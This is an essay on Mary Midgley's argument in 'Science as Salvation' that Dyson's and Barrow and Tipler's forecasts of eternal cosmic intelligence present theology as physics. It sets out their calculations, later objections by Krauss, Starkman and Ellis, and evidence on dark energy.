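# Mary Midgley's critique of Barrow, Tipler and Dyson on the cosmic future of intelligence

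## Midgley's lectures and the ideas behind them

Mary Midgley (1919–2018) was a British moral philosopher who wrote for much of her career about the hopes and stories that people attach to science. In *Science as Salvation* (1992) she criticised several physicists who had forecast that intelligence will fill the universe or live forever. Such forecasts belong to physical eschatology, which uses the methods of physics to study the far future of the universe and of life in it. Midgley objected that the physicists were presenting theology as physics, and that the future they promised was a poor thing to want.

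Midgley studied at Oxford, brought up a family, and joined the philosophy department at Newcastle in 1962. According to the Gifford Lectures' biography *Mary Midgley*, she stayed until the department closed and she retired as a senior lecturer. Her first book, *Beast and Man*, came out in 1978, when she was in her late fifties. In *Evolution as a Religion* (1985) she criticized biologists who drew grand prophecies from evolutionary theory. In her 1990 Gifford Lectures at Edinburgh she turned mainly to physicists, and she published the result in 1992 as *Science as Salvation*.

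The Gifford Lectures suited the subject unusually well. In *Lord Gifford's Will* (1885), the Scottish judge Adam Gifford left £80,000 to found lectureships at Edinburgh, Glasgow, Aberdeen and St Andrews in natural theology, the attempt to learn about God without appeal to revelation. He asked lecturers to treat the subject as they would astronomy or chemistry. He also ruled out any test of belief, so sceptics and agnostics could lecture as long as they were sincere inquirers. Freeman Dyson, a mathematical physicist at the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton, gave the Aberdeen series in 1985 and reworked it as *Infinite in All Directions* (1988). In his syllabus, *In Praise of Diversity* (1985), he described the sixth lecture as "an exercise in eschatology". The cosmologist John Barrow lectured at Glasgow a few years later. Two of the people Midgley meant to criticise had therefore given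 Gifford Lectures before she gave hers.

### Myth as a human need

By "myth", Midgley meant a symbolic story that shapes how people see the world, whether or not it is true. Evolution was one of her main examples. In her 1987 article *Evolution as a Religion*, she wrote that it works as a biological theory and is also the creation myth of the age, with a symbolic power "independent of its truth".

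Midgley gave a plainer example in *The Myths We Live By* (2003). Since the seventeenth century, people have pictured living things as clockwork. The picture influences even people who don't take it literally. It encourages them to think of living things as objects they could make, and might remake to suit themselves, and Midgley still found it in phrases such as "genetic engineering". On her account, the picture comes before the official theories because it determines which facts seem worth attending to.

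Midgley thought everyone needs such pictures because knowledge depends on them. In *The Idea of Salvation Through Science* (1992), an article that summarizes the core of the book in a few pages, she pointed out that even a scientific statement as plain as "this is carbon" means nothing to a person who knows no chemistry. Particular facts, she argued, depend on a general framework of concepts. That framework depends on some picture of the world, which is normally expressed in a myth.

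Midgley takes that last step quickly. Someone could grant that "carbon" makes no sense without chemistry and still deny that chemistry needs a story with symbolic power, and she does little in the article to answer this objection. Her examples support the claim better than her argument does, and they are mostly people who thought they had no myth. Bertrand Russell, for example, held that only particular propositions, about particular items, really have meaning. Midgley replied that this austere doctrine was itself "a wildly ambitious piece of metaphysics".

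In the opening pages of *Science as Salvation*, Midgley calls myth-making "a vital human function", so she does not criticize scientists simply for having myths. She objects to myths that pass unexamined as science, and she offers a historical explanation of how this came about. During the Second World War, the biologist C. H. Waddington could still promise that science by itself would give mankind a way of life. Then other scientists and philosophers, encouraged by Karl Popper, narrowed the word "science" to particular facts established by standard methods, excluding speculation about the world as a whole. Midgley argues that because the public still looked to science for guidance, scientists kept supplying world-pictures, but they had lost the habit of examining them or connecting them with other subjects.

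Midgley took one of her examples from the molecular biologist William Day, who ended a sober 1979 book on the chemical origins of life by predicting that a new species, "Omega man", would succeed humanity, conceivably in under 10,000 years. Day took this to be the next step in evolution, which gave his forecast the prestige of evolutionary theory. Midgley answered that Darwin's theory doesn't support such a forecast, because it has no next step. It explains how species respond to particular environments, and the resulting pattern is a spreading bush with no top. The idea of an escalator running upward from lifeless matter to humanity and beyond came from Lamarck and Herbert Spencer, and Darwin distrusted it.

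When Midgley complained about passages like this, some scientists told her that they come in first and last chapters, which everyone knows not to take seriously. She was unimpressed, and thought that an author who wants the freedom of myth can follow Plato by putting the story at the end, calling it a story, and explaining how it bears on the argument. She also wanted prophets to keep predictions apart from ideals, because a prediction needs evidence while an ideal needs reasons about what is worth having. Writers who blend the two can present a future as a duty because it is coming anyway, and as certain because it is good.

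Some scientists took Midgley's critique for an attack on science. She had tried to prevent that reading in her 1992 article, saying that most scientists do not write such speculation and many deplore it. James Gustafson (1993), a scholar of religion and ethics, found her equally impatient with the radical view that all knowledge is only a social construction in his long review, *Scientific Dreamers and Religious Speculation*.

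Midgley was a clergyman's daughter, but she realised while still young that she was not a Christian, and Gustafson calls her "candidly a nontheistic humanist". She could be blunt about theology. After reading another writer's summary of the Swiss Protestant theologian Karl Barth's views on the creation, she remarked that it sounded "quite simply mad". Yet she thought the religious attitude essential to a good human life, so she did not mean it as an insult in itself when she called a forecast religious. By faith she meant a sense of having one's place in an ordered whole larger than oneself, and she noted that Taoism provides this without a God.

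### Bernal's forecast of 1929

Midgley traced the physicists' vision back to J. D. Bernal, an Irish crystallographer whose short book *The World, the Flesh and the Devil* appeared in 1929. The title stands for humanity's struggles with the forces of nature, with the body and other living things, and with its own desires and stupidities. The forecast relevant here concerns the first struggle.

In *The World, the Flesh & the Devil*, Bernal argued that people who learned to live on sunlight in space could multiply enormously, because the earth catches only about one part in two billion of the sun's output. He imagined them living in hollow globes some ten miles across, built mostly from asteroids. A hard transparent skin would let in sunlight, and a layer beneath it would capture the energy much as a leaf does. Twenty or thirty thousand people might float about inside, recycling everything,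 and in time each colony would build another globe next to its own. Eventually, competition for sunlight, or the knowledge that the sun was failing, would drive some colony to leave for other stars.

Bernal thought that stars waste their stored energy and that the settlers would turn them into efficient heat engines. By managing stars this way, he thought, intelligence could probably prolong the life of the universe to "many millions of millions of times" its natural span.

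"Pork Pie in the Sky", an editorial on Midgley's book in the journal *Philosophy*, reproduces several of these lines but omits the sentence just before the last promise. In that sentence, Bernal concedes that the second law of thermodynamics may prevail in the end whatever anyone does. The omission hides how modest he was by later standards. He suggested that the end of the universe could be delayed for a very long time, while his successors looked for a way to make life endless.

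Bernal was also more self-aware than a summary of his globes suggests. The book opens by distinguishing a future of desire from a future of fate, and he warns that desires are "the most delusive guides" in scientific prediction. He also observes that hopes for the species replace hopes for the soul as religion gives way to science, which is an excellent statement of Midgley's own theme. Despite his warning, he gave his scheme, or something like it, about an even chance of happening.

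Midgley was struck by who would be in charge in Bernal's future. In her 1987 article she picked out his suggestion that scientific institutions would gradually become the government, and that scientists would finally emerge as a new species and leave the rest of humanity behind. She called the book a Marxist utopia. The label is a little loose, since Bernal wrote the book before and while he was becoming a Marxist, according to Verso's *Red scientist*.

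The later physicists refer to Bernal themselves, so the link between them does not depend on the resemblances Midgley saw. In 1972 Dyson gave a lecture in London in Bernal's honour about Bernal's book, and concluded that Bernal had been largely right, as McCray (2015) recounts in *The Pipe Dreams of Physicists*. *Pork Pie in the Sky* points out that Barrow and his co-author Frank Tipler also acknowledge Bernal. This history doesn't bear on whether their physics is right, but it does show that the ambition to reorganise the universe was half a century old before anyone made detailed calculations about it.

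### Why physicists expected life to end

The universe is expanding. In the 1920s astronomers found that distant galaxies are moving away from ours, and that the farther away they are, the faster they recede. In the simple models that physicists used in the 1970s and 1980s, the universe's fate depended on whether the gravity of all its matter was strong enough to stop the expansion.

The problem resembles that of a stone thrown upward, which escapes if it starts fast enough and otherwise falls back. Take a galaxy at distance *r*, moving away at speed *Hr*, where *H* is the present rate of expansion. Per unit of mass, its energy of motion is ½(*Hr*)². To escape, it needs at least *GM*/*r*, where *G* is Newton's constant of gravitation and *M* is the mass inside the sphere of radius *r*. If matter has an average density *ρ*, then *M* = (4/3)π*r*³*ρ*. Setting the two energies equal, the distance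 cancels out and leaves a critical density:

*ρ* = 3*H*² / 8π*G*

The critical density is only a few hydrogen atoms per cubic metre. A denser universe is closed, meaning that it stops expanding and collapses. A less dense one is open, and expands and cools for ever. Visible matter fell well short of the critical density, but astronomers could not rule out enough unseen matter to make up the difference, so both outcomes remained possible.

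Neither looked survivable. The second law of thermodynamics holds that the total entropy of an isolated system, roughly its disorder, never falls. In everyday terms, heat flows from hot things to cold ones until their temperatures are equal. Living things depend on such temperature differences, as engines do. An engine that draws heat at temperature *T*₁ and discards it at a lower temperature *T*₂ can turn at most a fraction 1 − *T*₂/*T*₁ of that heat into work. With the surface of the sun near 5,800 degrees above absolute zero and the earth near 290, the limit is about 95 per cent. If the two temperatures were equal, the limit would be zero, however much energy was present.

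An open universe gradually approaches that second condition. The last ordinary stars burn out after about a hundred trillion years, their remains cool, and the differences that life could exploit fade. Bernal's heat engines would delay this by using the stars' energy more carefully, but the supply is finite and would still run down.

In a closed universe, the problem is heat. As space contracts, it compresses the radiation that fills it, and the radiation grows hotter until the sky is hotter than the surfaces of the stars and everything made of atoms disintegrates. Davis gave the alternatives as "freeze or fry" in *Freeman Dyson on the Future of the Universe*, an interview for *Omni* magazine.

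The physicist Steven Weinberg wrote of this prospect that the more comprehensible the universe seems, "the more it also seems pointless". Dyson (1979), in *Time without end*, quoted the remark and rejected its premise. He argued that nobody can calculate the distant future in detail without including what life and intelligence may do to it, or discuss what they may do without considering their purposes and values. His argument brought questions of purpose and value, which were Midgley's subject, into a physics journal.

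Midgley's targets were Dyson's 1979 paper and Barrow and Tipler's *The Anthropic Cosmological Principle* (1986). Dyson argued that life in an open universe could go on for ever by living more and more slowly. Barrow and Tipler's book ends with life in control of all matter at a final state they called the Omega Point. Midgley's book came out two years before Tipler's *The Physics of Immortality* (1994), so it does not respond to that work.

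## The physicists' case that intelligence can last for ever

Dyson first gave his argument as lectures in New York in 1978, and the case for endless life comes in the third. He began by asking whether consciousness depends on the particular molecules in someone's head or only on how they are arranged, a question he couldn't answer. If it depends on the molecules, life needs warmth and liquid water, and it ends when the fuel runs out. Dyson assumed that only the arrangement matters, because he was "a philosophical optimist". Life could then move into whatever material suited a cold universe, such as a huge cloud of charged dust grains, an idea he took from a novel by the astronomer Fred Hoyle. He also assumed that protons never decay, since otherwise all matter would eventually turn into radiation.

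### Living slowly in the cold

The argument depends on a scaling law. If a living creature were copied with every energy reduced by the same factor, and the copy were placed in surroundings colder by that factor, it would go through the same states as the original, but more slowly. This is because in quantum mechanics, the rate at which a system changes is proportional to its energies. At half the temperature, a thought that took one second would take two. Dyson proposed that the copy would be alive and would feel no different. The law compares different creatures, each built for its own temperature, so it doesn't describe a single creature, such as a lizard, getting colder. Dyson conceded that nobody could yet test the law by experiment.

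If the law holds, clock time is a poor measure of how much a creature lives through. Dyson replaced it with subjective time, which accumulates at a rate proportional to the creature's temperature, *θ*. Each moment of experience also produces a fixed amount of entropy, *Q*, which the creature must get rid of as heat, and the energy this takes is proportional to the temperature too. So the pace of life falls with temperature, and energy use falls with its square:

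subjective time gained per second ∝ *θ*

energy used per second ∝ *Qθ*²

At half the temperature, a creature lives half as fast and uses a quarter of the power, so the same energy gives it twice as much experience. Dyson estimated *Q* from a human body, which gives off about 200 watts at 300 degrees above absolute zero. He assumed that a moment of consciousness lasts a second and got a *Q* of 10²³ bits for one person and 10³³ for the whole species.

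This simple plan fails because of waste heat. Dyson proved that a body containing *N* electrons can radiate heat no faster than a limit proportional to *Nθ*³. The heat a creature produces falls only with the square of the temperature, so below a certain temperature it produces heat faster than it can radiate it. That temperature is about 10⁻¹² × *Q*/*N* degrees, or 10⁻²¹ of a degree for humanity with the 10⁴² electrons of the earth's biosphere. A lowest temperature means a lowest rate of energy use, so any finite store of energy would run out.

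Dyson proposed hibernation as a way round the limit. A society could sleep for part of the time and go on radiating heat while it slept. If it is awake for a fraction *g* of the time, its average heat output drops to *gQθ*². It can then keep cooling, provided that *g* falls in proportion to the temperature.

Suppose that both the temperature and the waking fraction fall as clock time *t* to the power −0.4. Subjective time then accumulates as *gθ*, or *t*^(−0.8), while energy use falls as *gθ*², or *t*^(−1.2). Adding these up from the present time, *t*₀, gives:

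subjective time ∝ ∫ *t*^(−0.8) d*t* = 5*t*^0.2, which grows without limit

total energy ∝ ∫ *t*^(−1.2) d*t* = 5*t*₀^(−0.2), which is finite

Subjective time doubles whenever clock time grows 32-fold. The universe is now about 14 billion years old, so subjective time would double by the time the universe is about 440 billion years old, and double again by about 14 trillion. Dyson's scheme works for any exponent between 1/3 and 1/2. At 1/3 or below, the energy needed is infinite, and above 1/2, total subjective time is finite.

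In his example, Dyson chose 3/8, which makes subjective time grow as *t*^(1/4). He calculated that a society as complex as present-day humanity could live for ever, starting now, on 6 × 10³⁷ ergs. He compared this to eight hours of the sun's output, but at the sun's measured brightness it is closer to four hours. The error hardly matters, because by his figures a galaxy could support a society 10²⁴ times more complex.

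Dyson also wanted the immortal beings he imagined to remember their past. A digital memory built from a fixed number of atoms eventually fills up, so he proposed storing information in quantities that vary continuously, such as the angle between two stars. As the universe expands, observers could measure that angle to more and more digits. Memory capacity would grow only as the logarithm of time, but without limit.

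### From the anthropic principle to the Omega Point

Barrow and Tipler started instead from the anthropic principle, a term the physicist Brandon Carter introduced in print in 1974. In its weak form, the principle is that observers can find only conditions compatible with their existence. Hallberg (1988), in *Barrow and Tipler's Anthropic Cosmological Principle*, gives the age of the universe as an example. Stars have to make the heavy elements and scatter them in explosions before planets and brains can form, so nobody could find themselves in a universe only two or three billion years old. Martin Gardner, reviewing Barrow and Tipler's book in The New York Review of Books, called the weak principle a trivial tautology. Hallberg disagrees, arguing that working out what our existence requires can teach us something about the universe.

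The strong anthropic principle holds that the universe must have properties that allow life to develop at some stage. Centauri Dreams' *On John Barrow (1952-2020)* (2020) notes that this rules out a universe without life. The Final Anthropic Principle adds that intelligent information-processing must arise and that, "once it comes into existence, it will never die out", in the wording reproduced in Counterbalance's *The Strong Anthropic Principle*.

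These principles share a name, but accepting the weak one gives no reason to accept the others. The existence of observers shows that the universe permits them, but not that it had to produce them or that they will survive. Gardner traced Barrow and Tipler's last step to the physicist John Wheeler, who had suggested that a universe is fully real only if it contains observers. If so, the universe would no longer be fully real if life died out. Hallberg objected that Wheeler's idea is circular, because observers evolved through definite chemical events, which had to happen before anyone was there to make them definite.

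The physical forecast can be judged separately from the anthropic principle. Hallberg counted at least nine assumptions in it, all of them controversial or uncertain. Barrow and Tipler treat life as information processing, so a suitable machine counts as alive. They expect self-copying machines to explore and settle the whole galaxy within about 300 million years. A first interstellar probe would have cost between 30 and 200 billion dollars when they wrote, but they projected that in 800 years it would be no more of an expense than a used car. In *The Anthropic Cosmological Principle* they argue that once space travel begins, no physical barrier in principle prevents our descendants from colonizing much of the visible universe. Later still, life would give up molecules and live in plasmas and fields.

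Then the universe collapses, and the collapse provides the power. Space can shrink faster in some directions than in others. Faster shrinking compresses radiation more and makes it hotter, so an engine can run on the temperature difference between directions. Barrow and Tipler called this energy source gravitational shear. In *Intelligent Life in Cosmology*, Tipler (2007) argued that it is inexhaustible. He reasoned that the total energy of a closed universe is zero, because the negative energy of gravity balances the positive energy of everything else. As the universe shrinks towards zero size, the gravitational energy approaches minus infinity, so the positive energy available to life must grow without limit.

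Dyson had considered a closed universe in 1979 and decided that life there was doomed. By his formulas, if life raises its temperature as 1/*τ*, where *τ* is the clock time left before the end, it gets through the same amount of experience each time the remaining time halves. Going from one second left to half a second contains as much experience as going from half a second to a quarter. There are infinitely many halvings, so a finite stretch of clock time contains endless subjective time. But each halving also takes twice as much energy as the one before. Dyson regarded this infinite demand for energy as fatal, while Barrow and Tipler thought the collapse would supply it.

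Tipler (1989), in *The Omega Point as Eschaton*, set three conditions, besides a supply of energy, for life to continue for ever. Information processing must go on until the end of time along at least one path through the universe, the total amount processed must be infinite, and the amount stored must be able to grow without limit. Without the last condition, a mind would have a finite number of possible states and would eventually begin to repeat itself. The universe's collapse must also let signals from every region reach every other, so that all histories converge on a single final state, and Tipler expected life to steer the collapse that way. Barrow and Tipler write in their book that life at this final state, the Omega Point, will control all matter and store an infinite amount of information, and they remark in a footnote that a theologian might call such life omnipotent.

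Dyson's argument requires a universe that expands for ever, while Barrow and Tipler's requires one that collapses. Hallberg notes that Barrow and Tipler also speculated about a universe balanced exactly between the two, and conceded that one expanding well above escape velocity would rule out their final anthropic principle.

### Krauss and Starkman's objections to Dyson

In 1999 Dyson received a paper, *Life, The Universe, and Nothing*, from two friends, the physicists Lawrence Krauss and Glenn Starkman of Case Western Reserve University. They argued that he was wrong and that no civilization could last for ever. They accepted his scaling law for the sake of argument and attacked the hibernation scheme.

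A sleeping society needs an alarm clock. The clock uses energy and, like living things, has a lowest temperature at which it can work. Because it is built from a finite number of parts, it will eventually break, and nobody would be awake to repair it.

Krauss and Starkman's more general objection came from quantum mechanics. A finite system confined to a fixed volume has a state of lowest energy, with a gap between that state and the next one up. Once the temperature has fallen far below the gap, the system can no longer leave its lowest state. It may still hold information, but it can't process it. A mind with a finite memory couldn't avoid the problem by computing without giving off heat, because it must erase old records to make room for new ones, and erasing produces heat. If it never erased anything, it could only reshuffle the same data for ever, which Krauss and Starkman did not consider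 life.

Dyson was delighted, and wrote that it is "much more fun to be contradicted than to be ignored". After two years of argument by email, he concluded in *Is Life Analog or Digital?* (Dyson, 2001) that both sides were right about different kinds of life. Digital life stores information in separate states with fixed gaps between them, so it freezes as Krauss and Starkman said. Analog life uses quantities that vary continuously. His example was again Hoyle's cloud, which would spread out as it cooled. The number of quantum states open to each grain would increase as the 3/2 power of the cloud's size, so the cloud would never run out of states to move between.

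Dyson's reply deals with the frozen states but not the broken alarm clock, and it narrows his original claim. In 1979 his argument required life to depend on structure rather than material. By 2001 it required a structure that could keep growing, and his only example came from science fiction. He acknowledged that nobody knew whether human brains are analog or digital. Krauss and Starkman had not conceded when he wrote.

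### The discovery that expansion is accelerating

Meanwhile, astronomers had found a more serious problem. In 1998 two teams studying exploding stars reported that distant ones were fainter than they would be if gravity were slowing the universe's expansion, which meant that the expansion was speeding up. Cosmologists call the cause dark energy. The simplest candidate is a cosmological constant, an energy of empty space that doesn't thin out as space expands.

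Krauss and Starkman calculated that, with a cosmological constant, everything beyond our local supercluster of galaxies would become undetectable in a little over two trillion years, because the expansion of the universe would have stretched its light too much. The matter and energy there would also be out of reach. Empty space would stay at a constant temperature of around 10⁻³⁰ of a degree, and nothing could stay colder than that without using energy for refrigeration.

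Dyson's plan fails because of that small temperature. In his formulas, the energy needed for each moment of experience is proportional to *Qθ*. Hibernation spreads the moments out but doesn't reduce the energy each one needs. Only cooling does that, so if cooling has to stop, every further moment needs at least a fixed amount of energy, and a finite store can support only a finite number of moments. *The Beginning and the End* (2013) cites Dyson's later acknowledgement that his scheme fails if the acceleration continues. Even so, Krauss and Starkman put the physical limit on a civilization's life somewhere beyond 10⁵⁰ to 10¹⁰⁰ years, and thought it might be of more philosophical than practical interest.

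However, dark energy may not be constant. In *The Ultimate Fate of Life in an Accelerating Universe* (2002), Freese and Kinney showed that several forms of weakening dark energy would allow Dyson's strategy. In the simplest, the temperature of empty space falls in proportion to 1/*t*, which is faster than life needs to cool. But while the acceleration lasts, no community can gather matter from beyond its horizon, so its memory stays finite. Freese and Kinney concluded that life might then go on for ever, although no individual could.

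In March 2025 the DESI collaboration, which maps galaxies with a telescope in Arizona, reported that its measurements, combined with those of other surveys, fit a weakening dark energy better than a constant one. The preference ranged from 2.8 to 4.2 standard deviations, depending on which set of exploding stars the team included. Physicists usually require five before they claim a discovery.

If dark energy really is weakening and continues to do so, that helps Dyson's case more than Barrow and Tipler's. If it merely fades away, the universe will keep expanding and cooling for ever. For the universe to collapse, dark energy would have to become negative and pull space together. The surveys measure only its behaviour so far, and theories that fit those measurements can predict different futures. Collapse is therefore still possible, but the measurements don't show that it is coming.

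### The heat of collapse and Tipler's predictions

Even if the universe did collapse, life might not survive to the end. In 1994 the cosmologist George Ellis reviewed Tipler's *The Physics of Immortality* for *Nature* and objected that the rising temperature would break up molecules, then atoms, then nuclei. Storing and processing information, he wrote, "would be completely impossible in these circumstances". The philosopher Graham Oppy quotes the review in *Colonising the Galaxies* and agrees, finding it hard even to imagine life in conditions that tear protons and neutrons apart.

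Barrow and Tipler's definition of life gave them a partial reply. It counts anything that processes information as alive, so they could expect self-reproducing machines to survive both the cold of greatest expansion and the final heat, as Religion Online's *The Final Anthropic Principle* reports. But the definition doesn't explain how the machines would survive. Unlimited energy might power unlimited computing, but a computer also needs parts that stay distinct long enough for something to read them, and Ellis argued that nothing would stay distinct that long. Dyson's case had a similar gap, since he admitted that he had no idea what could do the work of nerves, eyes or a brain near absolute zero. His problem looks easier, though, because cold tends to preserve structures, while extreme heat destroys them.

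In 1989 Tipler called his theory falsifiable and announced four testable predictions. In *The Physics of Immortality* he predicted that the Higgs boson, a particle nobody had yet detected, would have a mass of about 220 GeV. Experimenters at CERN found it in 2012, with a mass of 125 GeV. The theory also requires a closed universe. Oppy noted that by early 1999 most cosmologists thought the universe was open, which would rule the theory out on the evidence alone.

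By 2007 Tipler accepted that the expansion of the universe was accelerating, but not that the acceleration would continue. He attributed it to the excess of matter over antimatter and proposed experiments to test this. The idea suited his theory, because he expected our descendants to convert matter into energy on an enormous scale, which would use up the excess. He had earlier expected intelligent life to be unique, or nearly so, but now argued that it must have evolved several times in the visible universe, or it could not survive to the end.

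Tipler had also come to think that the laws of physics make the survival of life necessary. He relied on unitarity, the rule in quantum mechanics that the complete state of the universe at one time fixes its state at every other time. The future therefore fixes the past, and Tipler took this to be teleology, or explanation by goals. He called the survival of life "one of the goals of the universe". But the rule would also hold in a universe that never contained life. Being able to calculate the past from the final state doesn't make that state a purpose, and it gives no reason to expect life to survive until then.

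## Whether the forecasts are theology presented as physics

A forecast can be wrong and still be physics, so the evidence against a collapsing universe doesn't show that Midgley was right to call the Omega Point theology. Her reasons for the charge don't all apply to the same people. She thought the forecasters were exploiting the public's trust in scientists, and she objected to their religious language, the purposes hidden in their reasoning, and their belief that progress is guaranteed.

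### Trust in scientists

Most people know little science, so Midgley concluded in her 1992 article that its authority over how they live must be moral. People think scientists are too honest to trade in illusions, modest about how much they know, and temperate enough to prefer a bleak truth to an enjoyable daydream. She agreed that these are virtues, but denied that they belong especially to science. She argued that because readers expect these virtues of scientists, they don't expect to hear superstitions from them, and fail to recognise the superstitions they do hear.

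Midgley's clearest example is the biologist Edward O. Wilson, who ended *On Human Nature* (1978) by calling for a mythology of scientific materialism "kept strong by the blind hopes" of a better journey ahead. By recommending blind hopes, Wilson gave up the first of the virtues. The charge is harder to prove against the physicists, because they offered calculations.

Dyson promised in 1979 that his arguments would be "rough and simple but always quantitative". He called his answers tentative and conceded that they might only reflect his optimism. Earlier papers on the end of the universe had struck him as apologetic or jocular, and he hoped to make eschatology "a respectable scientific discipline and not merely a branch of theology". But he sought that respectability as scientists ordinarily do, by publishing calculations that other physicists could attack, as Krauss and Starkman later did.

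Midgley's quotation makes Dyson sound less careful than he was. She has him promise that, however far we go into the future, there will always be new things happening and "a constantly expanding domain of life". His sentence begins, "If my view of the future is correct", but Midgley starts quoting after that condition. She also drops the phrase "new worlds to explore" from the middle without marking the omission. The omission matters because she has just told her readers that Dyson's creatures will have nothing else going on around them.

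Gustafson admired Midgley's book but thought Dyson more candid than she allowed. He pointed to *Infinite in All Directions*, where Dyson turns to the future, gives up "any pretext of being scientifically respectable", and makes no apology for mixing science with science fiction. Midgley had considered that excuse in 1987 and would accept it only from an author who explicitly withdrew the scientific claims readers would otherwise assume. Dyson's statement comes close to meeting her condition, though it can't cover his 1979 paper, which appeared in *Reviews of Modern Physics*.

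The charge fits Tipler's later work much better. Graham Oppy's *Colonising the Galaxies* quotes the opening of *The Physics of Immortality*, where Tipler appeals to "the solid results of modern physical science" and tells anyone who has lost a loved one, "Be comforted, you and they shall live again". Some 300 pages later, Tipler says he doesn't believe in the Omega Point, because its only support so far is theoretical beauty. Oppy suspects the beauty lies mainly in its promise to fulfil common human desires. Midgley had described this fault two years before the book came out.

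### Dyson's quarrel with Monod

Dyson also rejected the rule against mixing science with values, which he might seem to be breaking. The French biologist Jacques Monod had written in *Chance and Necessity* (1970) that "any mingling of knowledge with values is unlawful, forbidden". Dyson called him the "high priest of scientific rationality" and said he would defy him. He argued that the taboo was left over from the nineteenth-century battle between evolutionary biologists, led by T. H. Huxley, and churchmen, led by Bishop Wilberforce. Huxley had won, but in Dyson's view Monod and Weinberg were "still fighting Bishop Wilberforce's ghost".

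Dyson preferred the eighteenth century, when the astronomer Thomas Wright argued that an infinite creator would fill space with other systems of stars. Wright made the argument in 1750, and William Herschel's observations supported him 35 years later. The example shows that theology once helped to inspire a good guess, but not that the theological argument was sound.

Midgley agreed with more of this than her attack suggests. In her 1992 article, she complains that the "scientific attitude" is still expressed in Huxley's language and tied to his local battles. Monod thought he was purging science of hidden drama, but Midgley argued in *Science as Salvation* that thinkers like him were "only dealing in different dramas". Monod had compared the origin of life to a winning number at Monte Carlo. According to Gustafson, Midgley pointed out that people build casinos on purpose, to produce winners.

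Midgley could object to Dyson's bringing in values only if he let them stand in for evidence, and on the whole he didn't. He admitted that his "philosophical bias" strongly favoured an open universe and that a closed one made him feel claustrophobic, but he said that observation would settle which kind we live in.

### The language of page 677

Midgley quotes the Omega Point passage that ends the main text of *The Anthropic Cosmological Principle* as evidence of religious content. In that passage, life controls "all matter and forces" in every universe that could logically exist, and has stored everything that it is logically possible to know. According to the footnote, a theologian might call such life omnipotent, "omnipresent and omniscient". All three are traditional attributes of God, and Midgley comments that on this account "we" shall become immortal and eventually deified.

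Midgley leaves out the conditions here too. Hallberg quotes the preceding sentence, which says that all this will happen *if* life evolves in all the many worlds of quantum cosmology and *if* it continues to exist in them. Midgley's version also lacks the exclamation mark that Hallberg and Martin Gardner print at the end of the footnote. The passage was therefore more conditional, and perhaps more playful, than her readers would gather. But the conditions are a weaker defence for Barrow and Tipler than Dyson's "if" is for him, because their Final Anthropic Principle asserts that life will never die out.

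Gardner, in The New York Review of Books, thought that the Final Anthropic Principle left science altogether for "metaphysics and fantasy", and he renamed it the Completely Ridiculous Anthropic Principle (CRAP). He observed that Barrow and Tipler had reversed the usual story by having universes together create God. He compared the idea to the philosopher Samuel Alexander's 1920 account of a God who grows as the universe evolves, and to an Isaac Asimov story in which a supercomputer becomes a deity.

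Hallberg was kinder but gave Midgley's charge better support. He asked what had led Barrow and Tipler to their system, since the evidence didn't favour it over its many rivals. His answer was Pierre Teilhard de Chardin, a French Jesuit and palaeontologist who had retold the Christian story of sin and redemption as cosmic evolution. "Omega Point" was Teilhard's term for God and eternity. Teilhard had invented a second, spiritual kind of energy to escape the heat death of the universe. Barrow and Tipler thought modern cosmology made this second energy unnecessary.

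Barrow and Tipler kept another part of Teilhard's scheme. Teilhard believed that minds would unite only if a closed space pressed them together, and he relied on the surface of the earth to do this. Hallberg argues that Barrow and Tipler insisted on a closed universe for the same reason. If he is right, they chose a physical assumption partly because of a religious story. But they also had a physical reason, because the collapse of such a universe was supposed to supply life's energy.

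Hallberg doubted that the result could work as a religion, because it gives people no way of changing their lives and no link between their experience now and the end of the universe. This is awkward for Midgley, who in 1987 had described faith as chiefly a matter of attitude. She said golf isn't really anyone's religion, because it has no system of thought to justify its importance and changes little off the course. Barrow and Tipler's forecast has the content of a theology, with a vast system of thought and a kind of heaven, but it hardly offers a way to live.

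### Whether the universe needs observers

Midgley also saw purpose in the anthropic principle. According to Gustafson, Barrow knew that his reasoning came close to teleology and tried to avoid it by relying on physics and information theory. Midgley called this independence from teleology "wish-fulfillment". The anthropic view, she wrote, "would not be anthropic if it were not already teleological", because in it the universe demands observers and produces them to meet its need.

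That isn't true of the weak principle. As Gardner put it, because I am here, I know that my parents met. It doesn't follow that they met in order to produce me.

The strong principle is harder to judge, since it says that the universe *must* allow life to develop. But a requirement needn't be a purpose. Fire needs oxygen, for example, but oxygen doesn't exist for the sake of fire. If Wheeler was right that only an observed universe is fully real, then any fully real universe contains observers. That is teleology only if we add that the observers exist *because* the universe needs them.

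Barrow and Tipler do seem to add this in their final principle, if Gardner is right that the principle rests on Wheeler's idea. The universe's need for observers then becomes the reason life survives, which is what Midgley alleged. Dyson sometimes wrote in a similar way. Gardner quotes his remark that the universe in some sense "must have known that we were coming", but Dyson's 1979 calculation doesn't depend on that idea.

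In *Contributions of Tipler's Omega Point Theory*, Birtel (1995), a mathematician at Tipler's university, defended the theory against the charge of teleology. He argued that modern science forbids explaining structure by purpose but allows explaining purpose by structure. The structure of a heart, for instance, explains how it can serve to pump blood. In the same way, he said, the future influences the present because of its structure.

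However, Birtel also explains that Tipler's theory sets a condition on how the universe ends, and that this condition amounts to assuming that life continues for ever. In that case Tipler has assumed the goal from the start rather than found a structure that gives rise to it.

### Progress without a guarantee

In her 1987 article, Midgley traces the belief in ever-rising evolution to Lamarck and Spencer. She criticises Bernal and biologists such as Day, Wilson and Francis Crick, but doesn't discuss Dyson, Barrow or Tipler. Her argument still applies to cosmology, because Spencer thought his law of development held for lifeless matter and societies as well as living things. Midgley quotes a follower of his who boasted that it covered the whole universe, "from gas to genius".

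In 1992 Midgley argued that the Big Bang had made cosmology dramatic again, and that writers were again using "evolution" for the story of everything. Wilson's new mythology, for example, was to be an epic of evolution that began with the Big Bang. She presented the Omega Point as the supposed aim of that story. She ended by naming two superstitions that people mistake for science: "inevitable predestined future progress" and the idea that people are really the same as computer programs.

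The charge of presenting theology as physics fits Barrow and Tipler well. The assumptions Hallberg lists include that intelligent life always wants to expand and that human wealth will keep growing without limit. Neither is a law of physics, and the final principle then guarantees the outcome. Dyson calculated only whether life *could* last forever on a finite store of energy. His calculation doesn't guarantee that it will, because a society with enough energy might still destroy itself. Midgley moves from Barrow and Tipler to Dyson within a few lines, which makes him seem to believe in destiny too.

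In the preface to *The Physics of Immortality*, Tipler (1994) wrote that intelligent life must steer the chaotic universe into one of a few possible futures "in order to survive". He claimed that this lets physicists predict the far future despite the chaos. But the prediction works only if they assume that life will survive.

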